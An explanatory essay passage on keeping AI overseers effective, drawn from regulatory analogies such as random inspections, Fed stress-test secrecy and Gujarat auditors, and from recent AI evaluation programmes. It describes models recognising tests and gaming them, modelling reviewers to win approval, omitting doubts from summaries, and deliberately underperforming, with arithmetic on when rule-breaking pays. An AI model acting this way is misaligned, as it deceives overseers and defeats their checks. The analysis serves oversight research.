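*A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) separates the effect of irregular timing from that of secrecy. In its simulations, an auditor picks four of 12 rounds at random. In one version the audited party learns which rounds the auditor picked, and in another it knows only how the auditor picks them. Any difference in results between the two versions must come from secrecy.

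For an AI system, the equivalent of the fine might be a low score in training or the loss of some permissions. An AI system's overseer can also decide what to inspect after the work is done, which the EPA could not do because nobody can sample yesterday's air. If a developer keeps complete logs of an agent's work, it can choose 5% of the finished tasks for close review. The agent cannot tell from a task whether the developer will choose it, even if the agent knows the review rate and exactly how the reviewers work. But the review comes after any damage, so it suits mistakes that people can still undo. It also works only if the agent cannot alter the logs and the reviewers can recognise misconduct in them.

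### Unannounced inspections in practice

*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field experiment on illegal sales of hake, a fish. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others at random, and fined vendors who broke the rules. Random visits reduced illegal sales much more than predictable ones, even after the researchers allowed for cheating. Vendors found it easier to cheat under the predictable schedule, and there was weak evidence that they also got better at it over time. Some stalls in the inspected markets stopped selling fish during the experiment, so the researchers corrected their estimates for the change in whom they could observe.

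Enforcement lasted about a month, so the experiment cannot show whether vendors would eventually have adapted to random visits too. Long experience would not help firms predict the inspector who rolls a die, but real inspectors have habits, such as avoiding Fridays, that firms could learn.

Surprise helps inspectors find violations, though visible checks may prevent more of them. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, describes earlier research in which plainclothes inspectors caught more passengers without a valid ticket than uniformed inspectors did. That research did not establish that the clothing caused the difference. In theory, uniforms should deter more people from travelling without a ticket, because passengers who see inspectors expect more checks.

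Arriving unannounced does not guarantee a view of normal conduct either, as the hospital studies described earlier suggest.

Outside evaluators of AI companies face similar choices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that unannounced reviews would give evaluators more confidence that they were seeing normal conditions rather than documents and systems prepared for their visit. Spot checks could also show whether a planned review's findings still hold months later. But a company may need time to vet the evaluators and arrange secure access, and it might have to pause or change a large training run. Companies may therefore be less willing to agree to such reviews, which are currently often voluntary. Surprise also adds little when evaluators examine something hard to alter in advance.

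Unannounced reviews limit what a company's staff can prepare. An AI model doesn't need advance notice, because it can adjust its behaviour as soon as it recognises a test. Hiding the date from the company doesn't make the test harder to recognise.

### Keeping the test itself secret

Each year, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The result of this stress test helps determine how much capital (money from its owners that can absorb losses) each bank must hold. For years, the Federal Reserve kept many details of its models secret. Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020) quotes former Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, who warned in 2016 that full disclosure would let banks take risks that the models captured poorly.

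Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analysed whether a regulator should reveal its stress test models to banks. They found that disclosure leads banks to game the test, but that secrecy can make them avoid investments that would benefit society, for fear of failing.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Failing the test costs a bank 40. An honest bank could earn 5 from sound loans, but it thinks the secret model has a 20% chance of rating them too risky. Its expected loss from failing is 8, so it does not lend. A second bank could earn 5 from a dangerous bond that has a 20% chance of looking safe to the model. Its expected loss is 32, so it does not buy the bond.

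If the regulator reveals the model, both banks know in advance whether they would pass. The honest bank then lends in the 80% of cases where the model rates its loans correctly, and the second bank buys the bond in the 20% of cases where the model underrates its risk.

The regulator could instead keep the model secret and make the test easier. Suppose the easier test fails the sound loans only 10% of the time and passes the bond 30% of the time. The honest bank's expected loss is now 4, so it lends. The second bank's is 28, so it still avoids the bond. But if the bond were worth 30 to the second bank, only the original test would deter it.

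Leitner and Williams likewise found that an easier test can solve the problem of underinvestment, but that some disclosure may still be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if a bank's capital shortfall does relatively little harm. The best policy can lie between full disclosure and full secrecy. Under one simple kind of rule, the regulator reveals its model on one side of a cut-off and conceals it on the other.

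Secrecy about AI tests could have a similar drawback. A system that does not know what its testers penalise may refuse harmless requests as a precaution. Agents may also misunderstand what a test is for, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, so hiding the test's purpose makes a low score harder to interpret.

Guynn, in *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, argues that much of what regulators call gaming is indistinguishable from compliance, and asks whether someone driving at 74.9 where the limit is 75 is gaming the limit or obeying it. The comparison works if the test measures everything that matters, but fails if a bank improves its result without reducing its risk. Guynn finds this narrower argument for secrecy more persuasive, but still thinks the case for openness is stronger.

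### How the Federal Reserve gave up its secret

Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024, seeking more transparency and a say in how it sets the test. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) published its models in detail and asked for public comments on them, on the framework for designing the imaginary recessions, and on the scenarios for the 2026 test.

Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr voted against the proposal. In his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted that banks would move into assets whose risks the published models underestimate. He also expected them to take out temporary protection against losses, which they could not realistically maintain in a crisis. He feared that banks would manage their risks with the Federal Reserve's models instead of developing their own, so that everyone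 would miss the same dangers. He said the Federal Reserve acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate how much this would reduce capital.

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing capital requirements in place until 2027 so that it could consider the comments first. Barr objected again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026). He called the decision an example of the stagnation he had expected, because the requirements would not reflect the banks' latest risks.

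The Federal Reserve adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*), with Barr voting against. It will now invite comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn) adds that the averaging starts in 2028, so that it includes only models that have been through public comment. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level.

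All the large banks passed this year's test, but they had passed before, so the result is little evidence of whether banks are gaming it. The decision to publish the models will be hard to reverse because, as Barr pointed out in 2025, the Federal Reserve cannot make them secret again unless it changes them materially.

### Hiding the judge

In March 2019, Article 33 of France's justice reform law banned anyone from reusing judges' identity data to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict how they do their work. JURIST's *New France law bans use of analytics to determine judge behavior* (2019) gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison.

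According to Verfassungsblog (2019), the dispute behind the law began when Benesty created a website that let the public see how differently judges decided asylum cases. Judges flooded him with emails, and a judges' union published several critical articles. The reform that introduced the ban also made court decisions available online for free. McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions* says the ban aims to limit forum-shopping, in which people try to bring a case before the court most likely to favour them.

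Philippe Glaser, a Paris lawyer, doubted that the ban would change much. In *French law banning naming of judges “will not stop analytics”*, he told Legal Futures that French judges make most decisions in panels, and that nobody can know in advance exactly who will sit. Companies can also still study court decisions without using the judges' names. If Glaser is right, uncertainty about who will hear a case may protect French courts better than the ban does, since even a perfect profile of every judge would not tell a litigant which judges to expect.

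An AI developer could similarly assign reviewers at random and keep their names out of all data the system receives. This would help most where reviewers differ in strictness, as in the earlier example of the hidden approval threshold, and much less where they all follow the same rules. Copying a legal ban on profiling would work poorly for training, because training can strengthen whatever behavior pleases reviewers even if nobody sets out to study them.

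### AI systems that know little about people

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant proposed a more ambitious form of secrecy in *Thoughts on Human Models*, the 2019 essay with the city transit network example. They wanted more research on advanced AI systems that do not model people at all, mainly to keep human audits independent. A design that only looks good can be easier to produce than one that is good, and a system that models what inspectors approve of is more likely to find a design that only looks good.

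Removing the human model would not make the audit fully independent. When inspectors reject a flawed design, engineers change the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions whose flaws the inspectors overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than the one a human model creates, because it acts only during audits, while a system that models people can fit its work to their approval much more often.

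They also worried about programming errors. A system that understands people well is close to one that manipulates them, so a small mistake in its design could do more harm. But they accepted that a system that doesn't model people may be less useful. It is hard to specify what people want from a complex task without modeling them, and modeling people may be the best way to perform well on many tasks. They concluded that developers should decide early whether to model people very well or not at all.

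Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that avoiding human models would also rule out an important safeguard, which is having people oversee how a system reasons as well as what it produces. A system overseen this way is likely to learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. Shah thought this oversight could make AI much safer, and that a path to safe AI with very little human modelling was much less likely to exist. He still favoured directing AI towards work such as physics and engineering, which requires less knowledge of people than sales or marketing. Garrabrant answered that manipulation and badly overseen reasoning are different risks, and that researchers were neglecting ways to avoid human models far more than ways to improve oversight.

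Shah's point has become more important since then, because developers now rely heavily on reading models' chains of thought. But the o3 results suggest that a system trained on human text and on scores will probably acquire some model of its overseers even if nobody supervises its reasoning. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal seems more practical for specialised systems that can learn their task without training on much human text.

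### A secret key or a secret design

Developers could instead let a system learn about people in general but hide particular facts about them or about its training. Paul Christiano considered this in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*. A system that knew too little to predict what a person would say might have to answer questions honestly.

Christiano thought that some information about how people think would inevitably leak, because anything they make reveals some of it. Moderate leakage might be harmless, but a system that predicts human answers can use leaked facts that an honest system may not need, so leakage could favour the predictor over the honest system. Training a system to answer people's questions also shows it how they see the world, even if developers hide everything else.

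A commenter on the post raised the possibility of a system that forgets whatever it learns about a forbidden subject. Developers might train it against a second AI model that tries to extract the forbidden facts. This would measure forgetting only if the second model did not already know the facts, which is very difficult to arrange when the facts are about what people are like.

His broader objection was that safety should not depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from an AI system that keeps getting more capable. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works, and they keep only the key secret. If security depends on hiding the cipher's design, a single leak can expose everything. A good key is random, so general knowledge does not help anyone guess it, and its owner can replace it if it leaks.

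Christiano was more hopeful about training processes that are too complex for a system to predict because they involve other AI systems, which add complexity as they improve. He compared this to hiding a key, or to giving the defender more computing power than the attacker.

The inspector who rolls a die every morning uses the roll as a secret key. Everyone can know her method, and a leaked roll compromises only one day. The Federal Reserve relied on keeping its models secret, so publishing them exposed the whole test. An overseer's approval threshold works like the die roll only if she draws a new one for each decision.

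Secret designs are particularly fragile in AI development because a leaked document can end up in the text developers use to train later models. Developers can try to filter it out, but they have to find every copy and summary. Secrecy also conflicts with the need to publish enough about the tests for outsiders to trust the results. Random draws avoid this conflict because developers can publish the method and keep only the next draw secret.

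### Tests built from real use

A random draw still fails if the system can see which tasks are tests, so developers have started to build tests from records of real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026), researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. AI graders count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how often it will occur after release.

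*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) tested whether GPT-5.2 could recognise these replays. A separate copy of the model labelled conversations as real use or as evaluations. It labelled as evaluations 5.38% of the real conversations, 5.12% of the replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those in each of six groups of conventional tests. Metagaming followed a similar pattern, appearing in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones and 0.84% to 76% of conventional tests.

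Across several GPT-5 models, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the outcomes. On average, these forecasts were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. But they did better on larger changes, which matter more. The replays gave the closer forecast for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

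The worst forecast was for a habit of presenting a calculation as a web search. The rate estimated from the replays was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the software they used for the replays and the software that serves real users, and they may be able to fix those differences.

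Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent acts on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. They then asked a third model to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session. At first it picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time and other records, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

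Replays satisfy Christiano's condition fairly well. OpenAI has published the method, but a system that knows the method still cannot tell which conversations the researchers will pick, and users supply new ones every day. One possible weakness is that a more capable model might notice that it did not write the earlier replies in each conversation, which came from an older model.

More fundamentally, replays contain only situations that have already come up. OpenAI does not expect them to measure misbehaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a model did something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one case. The method also tests only the next reply, while an attempt to influence an overseer might take many.

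### When a model can tell real from synthetic

The UK AI Security Institute tests rarer and more serious situations, so it has to invent more of each test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. To check whether the simulated environment revealed that the models were being tested, the institute summarised tasks that its staff had given to Claude Code and ran them again in the simulation. Because the tasks were real, any remaining clues most likely came from the environment.

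None of the models in that study could reliably distinguish these reconstructions from the real sessions. Newer models are better at it. According to Anthropic, the institute found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, when asked, each told real data from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, while Opus 4.7 scored 68%. Guessing would score 50% if the two kinds were equally common.

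Opus 4.8 was even better at distinguishing the institute's actual sabotage tests from real use, and did so reliably. It never attempted sabotage on its own initiative in those tests, but this is less reassuring because it could recognise them. The institute advises caution in interpreting the results, partly for this reason.

In a similar comparison by Anthropic, Opus 4.8 easily distinguished fully simulated sessions from real ones, even though Anthropic had put more effort into making the simulations realistic than developers put into most alignment tests. The company suspects that text written by an AI model contains subtle clues of style and plot. The model found it harder to spot sessions that continued a real one in a working copy of the software. These consisted almost entirely of text from the real session, so the few invented turns at the end may have had little effect on its judgement.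 Anthropic adds that a malicious model could deliberately do badly on this measurement. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the company's report, leaves open whether such sessions count as a remedy for evaluation awareness.

Together, these results suggest that a test is harder to recognise when it keeps more of a real record. But a tester who keeps nearly all of the record can change very little, and so learns less about situations that nobody has faced.

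The inspection arithmetic illustrates how 79% accuracy could weaken a surprise check. Suppose that one task in six is a synthetic test, and that a system identifies both real tasks and tests correctly 79% of the time. Suppose also that it weighs gains and penalties as the factory did. When a task looks real, the chance that it is a test is only about 5%, so the expected penalty falls from 11 to about 3.3. The system therefore breaks the rule whenever a task looks real. This happens in 79% of real tasks but only 21% of tests, so overseers relying on the tests would greatly underestimate how often the system breaks the rule.

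To deter this system, the overseers would need a penalty of more than 198 instead of 60. If the system recognised replays as rarely as GPT-5.2 did, the chance would stay at about one in six and the original penalty of 66 would be enough. If the penalty is a low score in training, raising it also has a drawback, because the system can avoid the penalty by complying more often or by getting better at recognising tests, and either would improve its test results.

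## Safeguards that keep the overseer independent

An overseer of an AI system needs to be independent of its developer, which may pay her, control her access or decide what she can publish. She also needs to be independent of the system, which may supply the evidence she reviews or have learned what she tends to approve. An outside evaluator who takes no money from the developer may still rely on the system's own summaries. A company engineer who checks the system's code by running it relies less on the system but works for the developer.

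Most government rules on independence are meant to protect officials from the influence of money, jobs and friendship. An AI system offers none of these, so the rules apply more readily to the people who evaluate AI companies than to the systems themselves.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years.

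They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. Plants in the comparison group went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other group, the researchers changed several things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if the repeat measurements showed that their readings were accurate.

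Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants they audited also cut pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

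Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. The changes may well have depended on each other. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could still skip the trip and invent a reading if there were no chance of a repeat measurement. With repeat measurements but no central pool, honest auditors could still lose clients to lenient ones.

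An AI developer that picks and pays its own evaluator is in much the same position as the Gujarat plants, so assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally would suit that relationship. These safeguards would do less to keep graders independent of the AI system itself, which neither chooses nor pays them.

Repeating a sample of the checks could help with both. Suppose a grader passes 800 of an agent's changes, and experts re-examine a random 50 for the developer and find 10 unsound. The grader has then probably passed about 160 unsound changes, although with so small a sample the number could easily be from 90 to 260. The experts would need different evidence from the grader's, such as the results of running the code themselves, because they might make the same mistake if they read the same persuasive summary. The Gujarat engineers likewise measured the smoke again instead of rereading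 the auditor's report.

### Changing the inspector

Inspectors who keep returning to the same firm may grow friendly with its staff or stop looking closely. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories. Audit teams reported fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and when the supplier paid for the audit. The auditors were not assigned at random, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern.

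Every five years, accounting firms in China must replace the partners who sign a company's audit. Lennox, Wu and Zhang, in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), found that auditors corrected companies' draft accounts more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner's work improved, probably because he knew that a successor would soon see it. However, a new partner knows less about the company and may rely on its managers while he learns.

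Rotating inspectors works on firms partly because a firm's relationship with one inspector helps it little with the next. An AI system that has learned about people in general may predict a new reviewer almost as well as the previous one. Suppose the system predicts one reviewer's verdicts perfectly, and a second reviewer who follows the same rules would agree with her on 95% of changes. If the second reviewer replaces the first, the system can keep making the same predictions and be right 95% of the time, without having learned anything about the new reviewer.

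Rotating reviewers should matter more where they judge by personal taste. In the survey test described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted people much better from their interviews and other answers than from demographics alone. A system that lost this kind of detailed information each time its reviewer changed would be noticeably worse at predicting reviewers. However, a system without memory between sessions has no such information to lose. Where a product does keep notes on its users, deleting the notes would have much the same effect as rotation without wasting a reviewer's experience.

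Changing the type of check probably helps more than changing the reviewer. Learning what reviewers like to read in a summary doesn't help a system pass tests it has never seen. The Chinese result also suggests telling reviewers that someone will go over their approvals later, which could make them more careful however well the system predicts people.

### Limits on the next job

American law bars senior federal officials who earn above a certain salary from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao used this threshold to study how officials respond to the restriction. They found that salaries bunched just below the threshold. In agencies with broad regulatory powers and frequent dealings with high-paying industries, about 32% of regulators seemed to be holding their pay down to avoid the restriction, giving up around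 5% of what they could have earned. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules.

The study is good evidence that future jobs matter to officials. It also shows that officials can arrange their careers to avoid cooling-off periods. These periods may also deter people with industry skills from joining an agency, because they could not easily leave it. And since the prospect of a private job may make some officials stricter, as at the SEC, a ban could remove that incentive.

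In AI, cooling-off periods can protect only the human evaluators, and only from the developer's influence. AI companies have begun to use them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models from inside the company, under rules covering conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

A rule about individual careers may miss larger conflicts of interest. If a developer buys its evaluator, all of the evaluator's staff change employer at once. Goodfire, one of the four evaluators, studies the internal activity of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

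### Putting private contacts on record

After the 2008 financial crisis, American financial agencies published lists of their meetings about new banking rules. In *Don't 'Screw Joe the Plummer'* (2013), Krawiec used these lists to examine who met with the agencies about a rule that restricts banks' trading with their own money. Financial firms, their trade groups and their lawyers took part in most of the meetings, while consumer and research groups took part in far fewer. People outside the agencies could measure this imbalance only because the lists were published, though publishing them did not prevent it.

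Such records can also discourage firms from sharing information. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, argue that regulators often depend on firms for facts that the industry as a whole would prefer to keep quiet. After a series of tyre blowouts, for example, officials needed to know how much heat, low pressure, the tyres' design or the vehicles were to blame, and the manufacturers knew most about this. One firm may be willing to share what it knows, but only if its rivals don't find out. Coglianese and colleagues therefore want regulators to keep some of their contacts private. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure how much information regulators lose through openness.

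A developer can easily record everything that passes between an AI system and its overseers. It could then count how often an agent noted a doubt in its chain of thought but left it out of the summary that the reviewer read. This would directly measure selective reporting, though only for doubts that the agent wrote down.

A model trained against its chain of thought may learn to leave its doubts out of it. The chain of thought is therefore most useful when developers read it without training on it.

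### Two regulators for one bank

State-chartered banks in the United States have both a state and a federal supervisor, who take turns examining many of them on a fixed schedule. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues used this arrangement in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two supervisors treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners, who later reversed some of the cuts. Banks also reported worse loans when a federal examiner was in charge.

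The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The examiners seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and they may have had fewer resources. A bank with only a state supervisor would have looked healthier, and nobody would have had a tougher rating to compare with the state's. The drawbacks of having more than one supervisor are duplicated work and conflicting verdicts, and a lenient supervisor can undo part of what a strict one has done.

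The two supervisors had different priorities and did their own examinations. AI companies can arrange something similar by giving a government institute, an outside evaluator and an internal team separate access to a system. If all three rely on one agent's summary, though, their agreement adds little, much like the agreement between companies and the charities they had recently funded.

### AI evaluators from the same family

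Many overseers of AI systems are now AI models, often from the same developer as the system they check. Anthropic ran about 2,600 automated audit sessions on Claude Opus 4.8, in which other Claude models played the investigator and scored the results. It also had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise the new model's training transcripts. If models from one family share a mistaken assumption, the auditor may not notice the mistake in the model it audits.

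Graders seem to have encouraged Claude's habit of flagging minor decisions as judgement calls. A judge trained in a similar way might take this habit as a sign of honesty and raise the score.

Studies of older models give some support to this worry. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made highly similar errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Neither study tested the current leading models or examined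 whether a judge would miss deliberate deception.

A developer may still have good reasons to use a closely related model, such as its greater ability. Whether this is wise depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 unsound changes. A second reviewer from the same family is equally accurate overall, but it also misses 50 of those 100. A reviewer from another family misses 20% of unsound changes, twice as many, but its errors are independent of the first reviewer's. It would miss only about 20 of the 100, which makes it the better second check despite its lower accuracy.

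A second AI reviewer bought from another company may still miss the same faults as the first, because most developers train their models on much of the same human text, and some train on the answers of other companies' models. Developers can measure this overlap by planting known faults and counting how many both reviewers miss.

An overseer can be independent of the developer without being independent of the system. For example, an outside evaluator who uses the developer's model as a judge may be free to publish anything she finds, but she could still miss problems that the model fails to detect.

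### Measurements that bypass the watched party

China's automatic air monitors illustrate how much a more direct measurement can change what gets reported. Cities used to collect pollution readings and send them to the central government, which judged local leaders partly by the results. The government then installed equipment that sent the readings automatically. Greenstone, He and colleagues studied this change in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), using the different dates on which stations switched. Reported levels of coarse particles rose 35% immediately after the switch and stayed higher. People also searched online more for face masks and air filters, presumably because they now knew how bad the air was.

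The air would not have become so much dirtier on the day of each switch, so most of the jump must have come from earlier under-reporting. Automation worked because it removed a step in which an interested party could change the number. But there were still people around the equipment, such as the firms described earlier that ran the stations and also sold services to the cities.

Overseers can check an AI agent's work independently by using evidence that the agent did not write and cannot alter. For example, the computer that runs an agent's tests can send the results straight to the reviewer, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. A company can also use software outside the agent's control to record which files the agent opened and which messages it sent. Such records work no matter how well the agent understands its overseers. However, they are poor at showing whether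 a design is wise or a summary is misleading, and if training rewards good recorded results, the system may learn to improve those results without improving the work.

A machine-checked proof goes further. Somebody states a property exactly, such as that a program never reads memory outside its allotted area, and a person or an AI system writes a proof that the program has it. A small checking program then verifies every step. An elegant explanation or a confident tone cannot affect the result, so the author gains nothing by knowing what reviewers like.

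Evidence from software engineering suggests how much protection this gives. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate human-written code into machine instructions. They found more than 325 previously unknown faults. The central part of one compiler, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof, and they found no wrong translations there in six years of computing time. They did find some faults in the parts the proof did not cover.

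A formal proof covers only what its statement specifies. If the statement for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also require the output to contain every item from the input. A person has to notice that omission, and an AI system that writes both the statement and the proof may have learned what kind of statement people accept. Writing the statement independently of the system would avoid much of this problem. But nobody knows how to state "this system is honest" precisely enough for a proof checker, so release decisions will continue to depend on human judgement for now.

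### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators work inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

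Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and that it decides what information falls within them. These terms are better than METR's previous ones, under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it redacted nothing.

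In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for it but received free tokens for using AI models. METR has other funding, having raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted.

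METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to publish this. However, readers cannot check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

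Anthropic has compared METR's arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Those examiners answer to a public agency with legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Even with those protections, examiners can lose some independence. In 2009, a confidential review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its examiners had been too deferential to the banks. METR's staff could come under similar social pressure, and rotating them might help because that pressure comes from personal relationships.

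Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting company Accenture is closer to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic chose Accenture and will pay it directly, although Anthropic itself says the money should come from pooled or government funds, which do not yet exist (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. It aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them, including with funding.

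OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. The assessors are METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and the non-profit research laboratory Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that their access falls short of what Altman promised. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

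Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce controls the rest of its report and will say which requests OpenAI declined. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not see this evidence about systems that may already do much of the company's work. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have authority over the company, will receive the unredacted findings.

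Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December, Apollo was already at risk of being unable to determine whether the models might act against users, or whether safeguards would detect them doing so, because its access was limited.

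These terms all concern the developer, whereas the assessors' independence from the AI systems depends on what they examine and which tools they use. METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic for data analysis, so it probably relied on Claude models to help assess the company that makes them. At OpenAI, it plans to sample checkpoints from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and look for failures that existing tests missed. That would let METR examine how behaviour changed during training, as in the o3 study, and not only the finished model.

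Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them. An assessor whom the developer neither pays nor censors could run the same tests, honestly report the same good scores, and still be wrong about the risk.
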